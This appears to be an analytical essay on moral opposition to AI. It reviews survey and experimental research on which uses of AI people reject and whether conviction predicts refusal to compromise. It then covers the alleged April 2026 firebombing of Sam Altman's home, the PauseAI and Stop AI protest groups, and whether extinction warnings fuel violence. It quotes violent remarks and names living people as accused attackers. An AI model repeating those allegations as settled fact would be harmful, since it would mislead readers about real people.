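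Inzlicht also describes the people who moralize AI as a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), an essay by his former student Oldemburgo de Mello.

### Opposition that no benefit would change

Consequence insensitivity may reflect a moral conviction, but it may also reflect personal taste. Anna, who opposes legal marijuana because she dislikes the smell, might keep her view after learning that the drug is harmless. Likewise, a man who finds AI-generated pictures dull might still oppose them whatever good they did. People may also reject the premise of the question. A mother asked to imagine that an AI companion is safe for teenagers may instead answer about a real product that she has read is dangerous.

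Asking whether a use of AI would be wrong everywhere helps with the first problem, because people rarely think everyone else must share their tastes. But Morgan and Skitka's results showed that the answer is only a rough sign of moral conviction.

The researchers also used structural equation modeling, a statistical method that can test how many underlying attitudes best explain a set of answers. One general attitude explained people's answers better than separate attitudes to each use, so people who moralized AI art also tended to moralize legal AI. People with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers took the single attitude as support for the idea that moral feelings about AI come first and people find practical arguments for them later.

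The statistics don't fully support that conclusion. Suppose a shopper gets food poisoning from a supermarket's fish and then distrusts its bread, fruit and milk as well. All her ratings of the store would reflect a single attitude, but that attitude began with a specific bad experience. General distrust of technology companies could shape people's ratings of AI in the same way. When people answer all the questions in one sitting, their answers cannot show whether the moral feeling or the practical worry came first.

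People may also have practical and moral reasons at once. Whether their practical reasons look like excuses depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Inzlicht calls AI "normal technology" despite "all the hype and doom" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). A researcher who expected AI to do serious harm might have taken more of the practical reasons at face value.

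### Declining to use AI

The last study looked at behavior. The researchers gave participants from two of the surveys a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after the other. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that each additional standard deviation of moralization in the earlier survey went with a 42% decrease in AI use.

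For example, if a participant with an average score used AI ten times, one who scored a standard deviation higher would use it about six times. If the same proportion held further up the scale, someone two standard deviations above average would use it about three times. The difference is large, especially given that up to a year and a half had passed since the survey.

Because the survey came first, the task cannot have influenced the moralization scores. Participants' earlier habits may still have influenced both their scores and their behavior in the task. For example, someone who had never used a chatbot may have found AI more objectionable and been less comfortable using it to grade.

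Declining to use AI is also very different from using illegitimate means against it. Declining is legal, and the person who declines is the one who gives up its benefits. A vegetarian may turn down a free steak because of a moral belief, but that is little evidence about whether she would break a butcher's window.

### Jobs that people would not give to AI

In their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections of principle. The school's AI Institute summarizes the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults, each of whom rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940. Participants rated each occupation twice, first considering AI as it was at the time and then imagining AI that could do the job better than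 people and at a lower cost.

Friis and Riley found that people supported letting AI take over 30% of occupations (about 280), and 58% (about 545) if AI was better and cheaper. Objections to AI clerks, transportation planners and data entry keyers were mostly about performance. Objections to AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change even if AI was better and cheaper. Friis and Riley also developed a scale of moral repugnance, which measures the sense that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever the benefits. They conclude that only a small group of occupations is off limits on principle.

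AI still lacked support in about 395 occupations after the scenario made it better and cheaper, but not all of that opposition was a matter of principle. The scenario left other consequences open. A bus driver's daughter may oppose an excellent AI driver because her father would lose his wages, and she might change her mind if the government replaced them. The repugnance scale helps identify principled opposition because it measures perceived wrongness directly.

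Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found a single general attitude to AI, while Friis and Riley found a sharp distinction between AI clerks and AI clergy. These findings can both be true because the first study analyzed differences between people and the second analyzed differences between jobs. Suppose Dana rates her objection to AI clerks at 1 out of 7 and to AI clergy at 4, Luis gives 2 and 5, and Mei gives 3 and 6. A single attitude accounts for the differences between the three people, because whoever objects more to AI clerks also objects more to AI clergy. But all three object much more to AI clergy than to AI clerks.

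### Five qualities that predict what people accept

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, tried to predict which uses of AI Americans find acceptable. Their 589 participants matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each saw 12 uses from a list of 100, so about 70 people judged each use. Participants marked whether a use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone and whether it reduced accountability. Then they rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

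The average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy. To test their model, the researchers predicted the rating of each use from a regression fitted to the other 99. The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variance in the average ratings, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

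The table shows how much the average rating of a use changed when the share of people who ticked a quality was 10 percentage points higher and the other shares were the same.

| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Creates benefit | +0.27 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Dishonest | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Unnatural | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.10 |

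The 91.4% partly reflects how the researchers measured the qualities. Participants ticked them just before rating acceptability, and someone who already dislikes AI judges may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to express that dislike. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues calculated each use's qualities separately among people who accepted it and people who rejected it, then averaged the two. With this method, the qualities predicted 46.6% of the variance. This probably overcorrects. If people reject AI judges because they consider them risky, weighting both groups equally removes part of a real effect.

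The two groups agreed fairly well about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). So disagreements about a use of AI are often about whether it does any good.

People with more experience of AI also found its uses more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). This is some evidence that habit, as well as moral objection, explains why some participants avoided AI in the grading task.

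### Whether the findings conflict

Risk and benefit could predict this much even if most opponents were indifferent to them, partly because Eriksson and colleagues predicted averages. Suppose ten people rate two uses of AI, one risky and one safe. Two of them reject all AI and give both uses a 1. The other eight care only about risk, and give the risky use a 2 and the safe one a 6. The averages are 1.8 and 5.0. Risk explains the whole difference, even though two of the ten people ignore it.

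The five qualities also include moral objections that do not depend on results. Only about a fifth of participants thought it risky to lie to one's own AI assistant about one's preferences to get different recommendations, but they rated its acceptability at 3.89 on average, just below neutral. They rated a company deceiving an AI about its intended use at 2.44. Yet they mostly accepted an organization shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24). Eriksson and colleagues explain this by saying that people judge what the human does, and see deception as wrong in itself but shutting down a machine as a legitimate use of control.

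*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* attributes opposition to a general moral sentiment rather than to judgments of the risks and benefits of particular uses. But in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, consistent differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and a general dislike of AI cannot explain those differences. Friis and Riley also found that many objections disappeared once people imagined better performance. The evidence is consistent with most people weighing the effects of each use of AI while a minority rejects some uses regardless of their effects.

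### Moral messages and compromise

Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when someone comes to see AI in more moral terms, which none of these surveys can show. Their experiments with American adults covered two technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. They randomly assigned participants to read a message that opposed the technology on moral grounds, one that opposed it on other grounds, or a control message.

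Moral messages strengthened people's moral conviction about the technologies and made them less willing to compromise. Non-moral messages also persuaded people to oppose the technologies, but weakened their moral conviction. Either kind of argument can therefore win people over, but the two are likely to produce different kinds of opposition.

The difference can affect whether people compromise on a policy. If a city plans to install 500 surveillance cameras, a resident who objects to the cost may accept 100. A resident who thinks it is wrong for the police to watch innocent people has less reason to accept any, and may regard an offer of 100 as an insult. Results from earlier bargaining games also suggested that moral conviction makes people less willing to compromise, but the researchers had not changed anyone's conviction.

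Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause than the surveys, and their moral messages worked more reliably than Gantman and colleagues' message about sexual consent. However, the experiments do not prove that moral conviction itself made people less willing to compromise. A moral message can also make readers angry, and angry people may refuse to compromise even without a moral conviction.

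Refusing to compromise is also a legitimate means. A legislator who votes against every bill short of a total ban on hiring algorithms breaks no rules. Her refusal could make law-breaking more likely if nothing passes and her supporters conclude that lawful politics has failed, but that is a guess, and the evidence for it from the climate research is mixed.

### Weapons, judges and extinction

Two projects from 2026 deal with uses of AI that can kill people or send them to prison. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable.

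These statements come closer to the standard questions about moral conviction than a question about benefits does. But they do not show whether people would still object if the weapons had good results. Someone might call autonomous weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to shoot civilians, and change her mind if they shot fewer of them than human soldiers do. *Beyond Killer Robots* acknowledges that testing this would require questions that vary the weapons' performance, legality and harm to civilians.

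Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, planned an experiment that does vary performance. They registered it in May 2026, before collecting any results. The design has the following steps:

1. The researchers randomly assign about 1,500 American adults to consider either autonomous weapons or AI judges, which act either alone or under human oversight.
2. Participants choose between human decision-makers and the AI system when both produce the same results.
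3. The researchers then describe the AI as 1% better, 5% better and so on, up to 100%, in its performance, its equal treatment of people and its cost. People who reject the AI at every level on all three count as "never-switchers".
4. Finally, participants can cancel, reduce, keep, increase or double a $100 donation to an organization that campaigns against such uses of AI. Keeping the donation as it is earns the highest bonus, 75 cents, while doubling it or canceling it earns nothing.

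Raising the benefit step by step is better than asking once whether people would change their minds, because it can distinguish someone who wants AI judges to be twice as fair as human ones from someone who would never accept them. The donation is a weaker test of commitment, because the researchers will carry out the choice of only one randomly picked participant. The average cost of doubling the donation is therefore about a twentieth of a cent.

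Neither project concerns extinction, and donating to a campaign is legal. The research on moral opposition to AI described so far covers art, chatbots, companions, jobs, surveillance, weapons and courts. It measures whether people reject a use of AI, avoid it or refuse to compromise on it, but not whether they would excuse a lie, break the law or hurt someone to stop it.

The findings may not apply to people who fear extinction, partly because of how researchers identify moral opposition. Suppose a woman believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone and feels that stopping it is her most important moral duty. Asked whether she would still oppose AI if it proved safe and beneficial, she might well say no, since the danger is her only reason to oppose it. A test of consequence insensitivity would then classify her opposition as practical, even though she would get the highest possible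 score for moral conviction on Skitka's questions. An illustrator who rejects AI art on principle would pass the test, but may not fear extinction at all.

### Extinction as a campaign message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI work by showing messages to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers, who work for organizations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand AI regulation and argue that reducing the risks of AI requires public mobilization.

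They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

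Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these. The first fits poorly with the finding that messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than those about existential risk. The researchers think that worries about global security at the time may have helped the weapons messages.

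The ranking is also only relative, so a message can come last of six and still persuade many people. Participants said which messages they found compelling, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone then signed a petition or called a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

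An average over 1,063 people is also a poor guide to the few who react most strongly. If a warning of extinction leaves 95 people in 100 unmoved but persuades the other five to devote their lives to stopping AI, it will do badly in a message test and still create a committed movement. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people in the AI safety community were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggest that this makes them unusual.

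## People who believe AI will cause extinction: one attack and two protest groups

On April 10, 2026, a Molotov cocktail started a small fire at the gate of the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Very few people with that belief have been charged with violence against anyone who builds AI, so people arguing about what the belief leads to have relied heavily on his case.

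### What prosecutors allege and how the defense answers

Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the federal complaint alleges Moreno-Gama attacked Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he had said he was there to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives.

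The San Francisco District Attorney charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder and several other felonies (*Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He also faces two federal charges, which Courthouse News lists as attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Federal firearms law covers incendiary devices as well as guns.

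He pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been advocating "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, had acted in a mental health crisis, and did not want to hurt anyone (Associated Press, 2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into attempted murder to please a billionaire. She told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report.

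On July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. Ward said that the defense was not seeking diversion for now, and that the defendant had acute psychosis during the alleged attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides only whether prosecutors have enough evidence for a trial, not whether the defendant is guilty.

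The police have also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a plot, but if someone did plan the attack with him, the attack would be harder to explain by illness alone.

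### What his case shows about belief and conviction

Moreno-Gama almost certainly believed that AI would cause human extinction. Before the attack, he told reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race", according to *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026).

It is less clear whether he also had a moral conviction about stopping AI. No researcher asked him how far his position reflected his beliefs about right and wrong. The best evidence is a message he posted in December 2025 on a Discord chat server run by the protest group PauseAI: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). He may have written this because he felt a duty to stop AI, but a person urging others to phone their representatives could have written the same thing.

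Abrams, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, writes that the accused man's "mindset" about extinction led him to attack Altman. Abrams treats an allegation as fact and leaves out the psychosis that the man's lawyer describes. Psychosis would not rule out a role for the belief, however. People with psychosis can take ideas from a real public debate, and the illness may then affect how certain they are of those ideas or what they feel they must do about them. If both contributed, this one case can't show what the man would have done with the same belief if he had not been ill.

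His ties to organized groups were slight. PauseAI says he was never a member. It told Goldman that he had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting after getting a firm yes.

Both groups have a strong interest in distancing themselves from him, though anyone who was on the servers could contradict their accounts. If Stop AI's account is right, he was thinking about violence months before the attack. The rule kept discussion of violence off the forum, but may also have meant that nobody there tried to talk him out of it.

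### A shooting over a data center

Four days before the attack on Altman's house, a man fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis who had recently backed a data center project. Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS" (Abrams, 2026, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*).

Commentators often mention the two attacks together, though Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* and HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* both point out that two incidents do not amount to a unified movement. The note in Indianapolis did not mention extinction, and residents had been protesting about the project's effects on the environment and their neighborhood. Someone may oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills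 and dismiss the idea that AI will kill everyone. Counting the shooting as an attack motivated by belief in extinction would double the number of such attacks in April 2026 without any evidence that the gunman held that belief.

Much of the online hostility to AI also has sources other than the belief that it will cause extinction. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies terrorism and security, traces violent opposition to AI to worries about the economy, the environment and quality of life, and to anger at corporations. It describes a small but growing number of the comments it studied as violent. The most common threat it found was to sabotage data centers.

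### Two groups with the same fear and different rules

PauseAI and Stop AI campaign against the development of advanced AI because they fear it will cause human extinction. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, and it has grown into an international movement with local chapters. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads a separate organization, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI.

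| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A halt to "dangerous frontier AI" | An end to the development of artificial superintelligence |
| Breaking the law | Forbids it | Uses civil disobedience |
| Violence | Forbids it | Forbids it, and counts damage to property as violence |
| Typical actions | Permitted demonstrations, meetings with legislators | Blockades, protests at company offices |

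The founders of Stop AI left PauseAI because of this disagreement over the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, both groups say they do not allow "even joking about violence". Stop AI's current leaders describe themselves as "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements".

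Stop AI modeled itself on climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion. In September and October 2024, members blocked the road outside OpenAI's offices once and the entrance twice. Kirchner and Reichstadter went on trial for these blockades on January 6, 2025. In February, police arrested three members who had barricaded the office doors and allegedly refused to leave.

According to Techdirt, the jury trial of Kirchner, Reichstadter and two other Stop AI members began on October 20, 2025, but the group's press release for an event on November 21 described the trial as still to come. On November 3, the group's public defender served Altman with a subpoena at a speaking event. Stop AI said it wanted the jury to ask him about the danger of extinction. In early December, police jailed Reichstadter for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

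The protesters broke the law, but they also used the legal system to make their case. They attended at least some of their trials, argued before a jury and used a subpoena to try to call Altman as a witness. The subpoena suggests they accepted that the courts had some authority over them.

The comparison between the groups shows that believing AI will cause extinction does not determine which means a person will accept, but it doesn't show that PauseAI's stricter rule makes its members more law-abiding. PauseAI expelled two people who wanted to break the law, and others who agreed with them could join Stop AI. Through this sorting, the groups would differ even if their rules had never changed anyone's mind. To find out whether the rules restrain people, a researcher would have to ask members about law-breaking when they join and again a year or two later.

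### Sam Kirchner's break with nonviolence

In November 2025, Kirchner assaulted another member of Stop AI who had refused to give him access to the group's money. Goldman identifies the victim as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and reports that Kirchner had suggested giving up nonviolence. In a statement that Techdirt reprints, the group said Kirchner's behavior had made the victim afraid that he might get a weapon and use it against people working on superintelligence.

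Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the main AI companies. Members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility. But on November 21 they found his home unlocked and empty, with his laptop and phone still there. He missed a court hearing that day, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". The company locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees to hide their badges when they left. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, and Goldman does not report that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

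Kirchner's public statements are better evidence of moral conviction than Moreno-Gama's message about midnight. In the press release for November 21, he said the defendants were acting on a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, and that letting it continue would be equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone he loved. If he meant this, he saw blocking OpenAI's doors as his duty, which fits Skitka's description of a moral imperative.

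He also gave a reason for breaking the law that had nothing to do with duty, saying on a podcast in October 2024 that if everyone is going to die soon, "your criminal record doesn't matter". Someone who expects the world to end in three years may think that a ten-year sentence is no worse than a three-year one, and so be less deterred by it. Believing that extinction is near could therefore make people more likely to break the law, even without moral conviction. The climate surveys did not test this, because they covered disasters that most people would survive.

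Other things may have mattered more in Kirchner's case. The only reported assault was on a fellow activist, over money. Kirchner had stayed in a homeless shelter for four months after moving to San Francisco. The group called him volatile and erratic, and one member said he hoped Kirchner was still alive.

Kirchner's co-founder Reichstadter also used violent language, writing in September 2024 that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger they posed, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Techdirt quotes this as one of several warning signs. The sentence is hard to reconcile with a ban on jokes about violence, though it is not a call to shoot anyone. Stop AI says it removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner in 2025.

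The members who reported Kirchner also believed that OpenAI might kill everyone, and they acted to protect its employees from him. At least one AI safety advocate outside the group phoned the companies' security teams too. They may have been convinced that nobody should use violence, like the students who opposed torture, or they may have feared what a shooting would do to their cause, and they mentioned both reasons in their statements.

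### Why AI safety advocates reject violence

Critics have often told people who warn about extinction from AI that they would be bombing AI companies if they really believed it. They reply partly that such violence is wrong and partly that it wouldn't help.

Stop AI takes the first approach when it says, "We wish no harm on anyone, including the people developing artificial superintelligence." Elmore describes her work as "democratic change through democratic means". On this view, having the right goal does not entitle a person to force it on everyone else.

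Some advocates want governments to use force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *TIME* magazine in 2023 that states should be prepared to enforce an international ban on advanced AI even by military means. Critics have treated this as a call to violence. Defenders answer that states enforce many laws by force, and that preventing everyone's death would be an unusually good reason to do so. Unlike an individual attacker, who has only his own opinion that he is right, a government can claim the authority to enforce a ban.

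This distinction depends on caring who makes a decision and how. The moral mandate effect would lead us to expect less of that care from people with strong convictions, so the distinction is some evidence against the simple view that the end justifies anything to them. But the people who draw it in public are mostly leaders and writers, who would damage their cause if they said anything else. No one has surveyed ordinary supporters about it, so we don't know what they think in private.

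Advocates argue that violence would not stop AI development because many companies in several countries are working on it. An attack on one executive would leave his company, its rivals and their computers in place. Advocates also expect violence to backfire by helping critics discredit the movement and giving governments a reason to crack down on protest. Governments might also start to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder to get. John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about extinction from AI, publicly pleaded with Kirchner not to use violence because it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement".

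Even with all of humanity at stake, a tiny chance of success isn't enough to justify an attack, because the attack could also make extinction more likely. To use invented figures, suppose an attacker believes his attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 3 in 1,000 chance of destroying support for a treaty that would have prevented it. By his own estimates, the attack makes extinction more likely. Larger stakes don't change this, because they raise the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion.

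Members of Stop AI liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often than violent ones. Most of those campaigns were attempts to bring down a government or win independence, so the finding may not apply to the narrower aim of banning a technology, although it is hard to see why violence would work better for that aim.

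An argument based on consequences can fail to persuade someone who disagrees about the facts. If Kirchner came to think that a shooting would slow OpenAI down, Sherman's warning would no longer give him a reason to hold back, but a conviction that killing is wrong still would. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing matters even more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

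### Whether warnings of extinction are to blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, holds apocalyptic rhetoric partly responsible. In December 2024, well before the attack, she asked whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against modern technology. A year later, in Techdirt, she argued that talk of imminent doom can radicalize vulnerable people. After the attack, she told Goldman that this can happen "even without explicit calls for violence", and asked how long the people "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility.

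Weiss-Blatt deserves some credit for her advance warning. But someone in almost any large movement will eventually do something violent, so a prediction with no date or number is likely to come true whether or not rhetoric is the cause.

Abrams also thinks that apocalyptic language may be making violence worse, because people who expect the end of the world will tolerate more risk and support more extreme action to prevent it. She compares this language with the propaganda of the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to justify brutality. Unlike Weiss-Blatt, she puts much of the blame on the AI industry. Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Abrams wants companies to be open about risks but to describe them soberly.

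Her comparison with the Islamic State leaves out an important difference. The Islamic State's leaders told their followers to kill and organized them to do it, while PauseAI tells its followers to write to Congress.

A third view is that optimism about AI contributes to extremism. According to Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. If hopelessness contributes to violence, groups that tell frightened people they can still stop AI lawfully may make violence less likely. But evidence from the climate movement is mixed on whether despair leads people to break the law.

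The activists reject the charge. Elmore said she had been "really smeared with a connection to this event" while she was preparing a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Other advocates see a double standard, since people do not usually hold all environmentalists responsible for arson by a few of them. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He thinks ignoring their concerns is more dangerous, and gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machines.

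Advocates also say that a warning is not an incitement. American law draws a similar line, treating speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. A claim that AI will probably kill everyone falls far short of that standard, and Reichstadter's remark about bullets most likely does too.

But Weiss-Blatt does not accuse Elmore of incitement, and says explicitly that Elmore never advocates violence. She claims that the warnings help cause attacks, which may be true even if the people who give them have done nothing wrong. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a factory is poisoning a river, and a reader smashes the factory's windows because of the report. Few people would conclude that the paper should have kept quiet. They would judge it more harshly if it had exaggerated, and more harshly still if it had printed the manager's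 home address.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the warnings are true. Weiss-Blatt calls the talk of extinction "extreme (and misleading)", and if she is right, the movement is risking violence for no benefit. People who think extinction is likely believe silence would be far more dangerous than an occasional attack. Neither the Altman case nor research on moral conviction can show which side is right about AI.

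Researchers could test the claim about cause by randomly assigning people to read a warning of extinction, a sober account of the same risks or something unrelated, and then asking whether they would excuse an attack on an AI company. Commentators on both sides have instead argued from the histories of Moreno-Gama and Kirchner.

### Criticism of AI and extremism

American security agencies have begun to watch for this kind of violence. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) summarizes a report by *Wired* on unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centers. The documents warn that widespread use of AI could contribute to social unrest and, in some cases, violence.

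The Counter Extremism Project draws on an April 2026 analysis in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The analysis traces opposition to AI to several sources, including insecure jobs, the energy and water that data centers use, and fear of mass surveillance. It treats fear of extinction as a special case because extinction, unlike a layoff, has not happened yet, so people who fear it have to rely on others' predictions. On this account, the danger of violence depends on how credible those predictions seem and whether it still seems possible to stop AI lawfully.

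The same analysis addresses the objection that hundreds of millions of people have grievances about AI, yet fewer than five alleged attackers have acted on them. It responds that grievances are necessary for such violence but not sufficient. This makes the theory harder to refute but less useful, because a condition shared by so many people does little to identify the few who might attack. The analysis describes itself as a theoretical framework that does not test its claims on data or predict how often attacks will happen.

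It also cautions against treating skepticism about AI as a sign of extremism. Many of the complaints are legitimate, and if the authorities treat people as suspects for making them, those people may conclude that lawful protest is pointless. HSToday likewise warns against taking the two attacks as proof that all anti-AI sentiment is dangerous. This caution applies especially to PauseAI, because an agency that grouped PauseAI's members with Kaczynski would be punishing them for choosing lawful means.

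In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* examines the record of anti-AI violence so far, and how and why new terrorist causes have emerged in the past. Historical comparison is sensible when there are so few attacks to study, but the causes that come to mind most easily are the ones that produced terrorism. Any estimate of the risk from AI also has to account for the many causes that frightened or angered people but did not lead to terrorism.

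### How many people are concerned and how many attack

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of American adults were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so this is about 197 million people.

People who feared extinction from AI have carried out at most a handful of known attacks. Moreno-Gama is the clearest case, if the allegations are true. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence. She does not say that any of the six died in an attack on people building AI. Even five attackers would be only one for every 39 million concerned adults.

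Probably only a minority of those 197 million people believe AI will cause extinction, and even fewer hold a moral conviction about it. A woman who puts the chance at 2% may be very concerned, because extinction would kill everyone, but she does not think it likely. Her neighbor may think it likely but see it as a problem for engineers that he has no duty to act on. The poll would count both as concerned, along with people who had never thought about the question before the interview. Concern also does not imply opposition to AI. Musk, for example, warns about its dangers while developing it.

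If only one in a hundred of the concerned adults believes AI will cause extinction and has a strong moral conviction that it must be stopped, that is still about 2 million people. If all five attackers came from this group, 1 in 400,000 of its members would have attacked anyone. Police who watched the whole group would be watching 399,999 harmless people for every attacker.

Other apocalyptic beliefs are just as poor a guide to how people will act. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said that "we are living in the end times". That is about 100 million adults, nearly all of whom lead ordinary, law-abiding lives.

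### Why a list of attackers cannot show what conviction does

A rare outcome can still have a strong predictor. Few smokers get lung cancer in any given year, but smokers get it far more often than nonsmokers. Strong conviction might likewise make an attack many times more likely, even though attacks would still be very rare. Researchers can't test this with a list of attackers alone, because they also need to know how common strong conviction is among people who did not attack anyone.

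The table shows why this matters, using an invented movement of 10,000 people that has produced five attackers, four of them strongly convinced. Only the number of strongly convinced people in the movement changes from row to row.

| Strongly convinced people in the movement | Attackers among them | Attackers among the rest | Risk among the convinced, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 (1 in 500) | 1 in 8,000 | 16 times as high |
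| 8,000 | 4 (1 in 2,000) | 1 in 2,000 | The same |
| 9,500 | 4 (about 1 in 2,400) | 1 in 500 | About a fifth as high |

In the second row, conviction makes no difference to whether someone turns violent, and in the third, the convinced are much less dangerous than the rest. In either case, a journalist who profiled the five attackers would find that four were deeply convinced, and might well write that conviction leads to violence. The third row is plausible because people who join a group like PauseAI probably have strong convictions already, and some of those convictions may be about nonviolence.

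Rates from a single small group can also mislead. Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a report that Techdirt cites. One of these roughly 19 people apparently renounced nonviolence, which is more than 5%. But Stop AI attracted this attention because Kirchner disappeared, and the average would be far lower if it included the many activist groups of that size in which no one has threatened anybody. The reports from Indianapolis are more useful because Abrams mentions the other opponents too. Many of Gibson's constituents objected loudly to the data center, and only one fired at his house.

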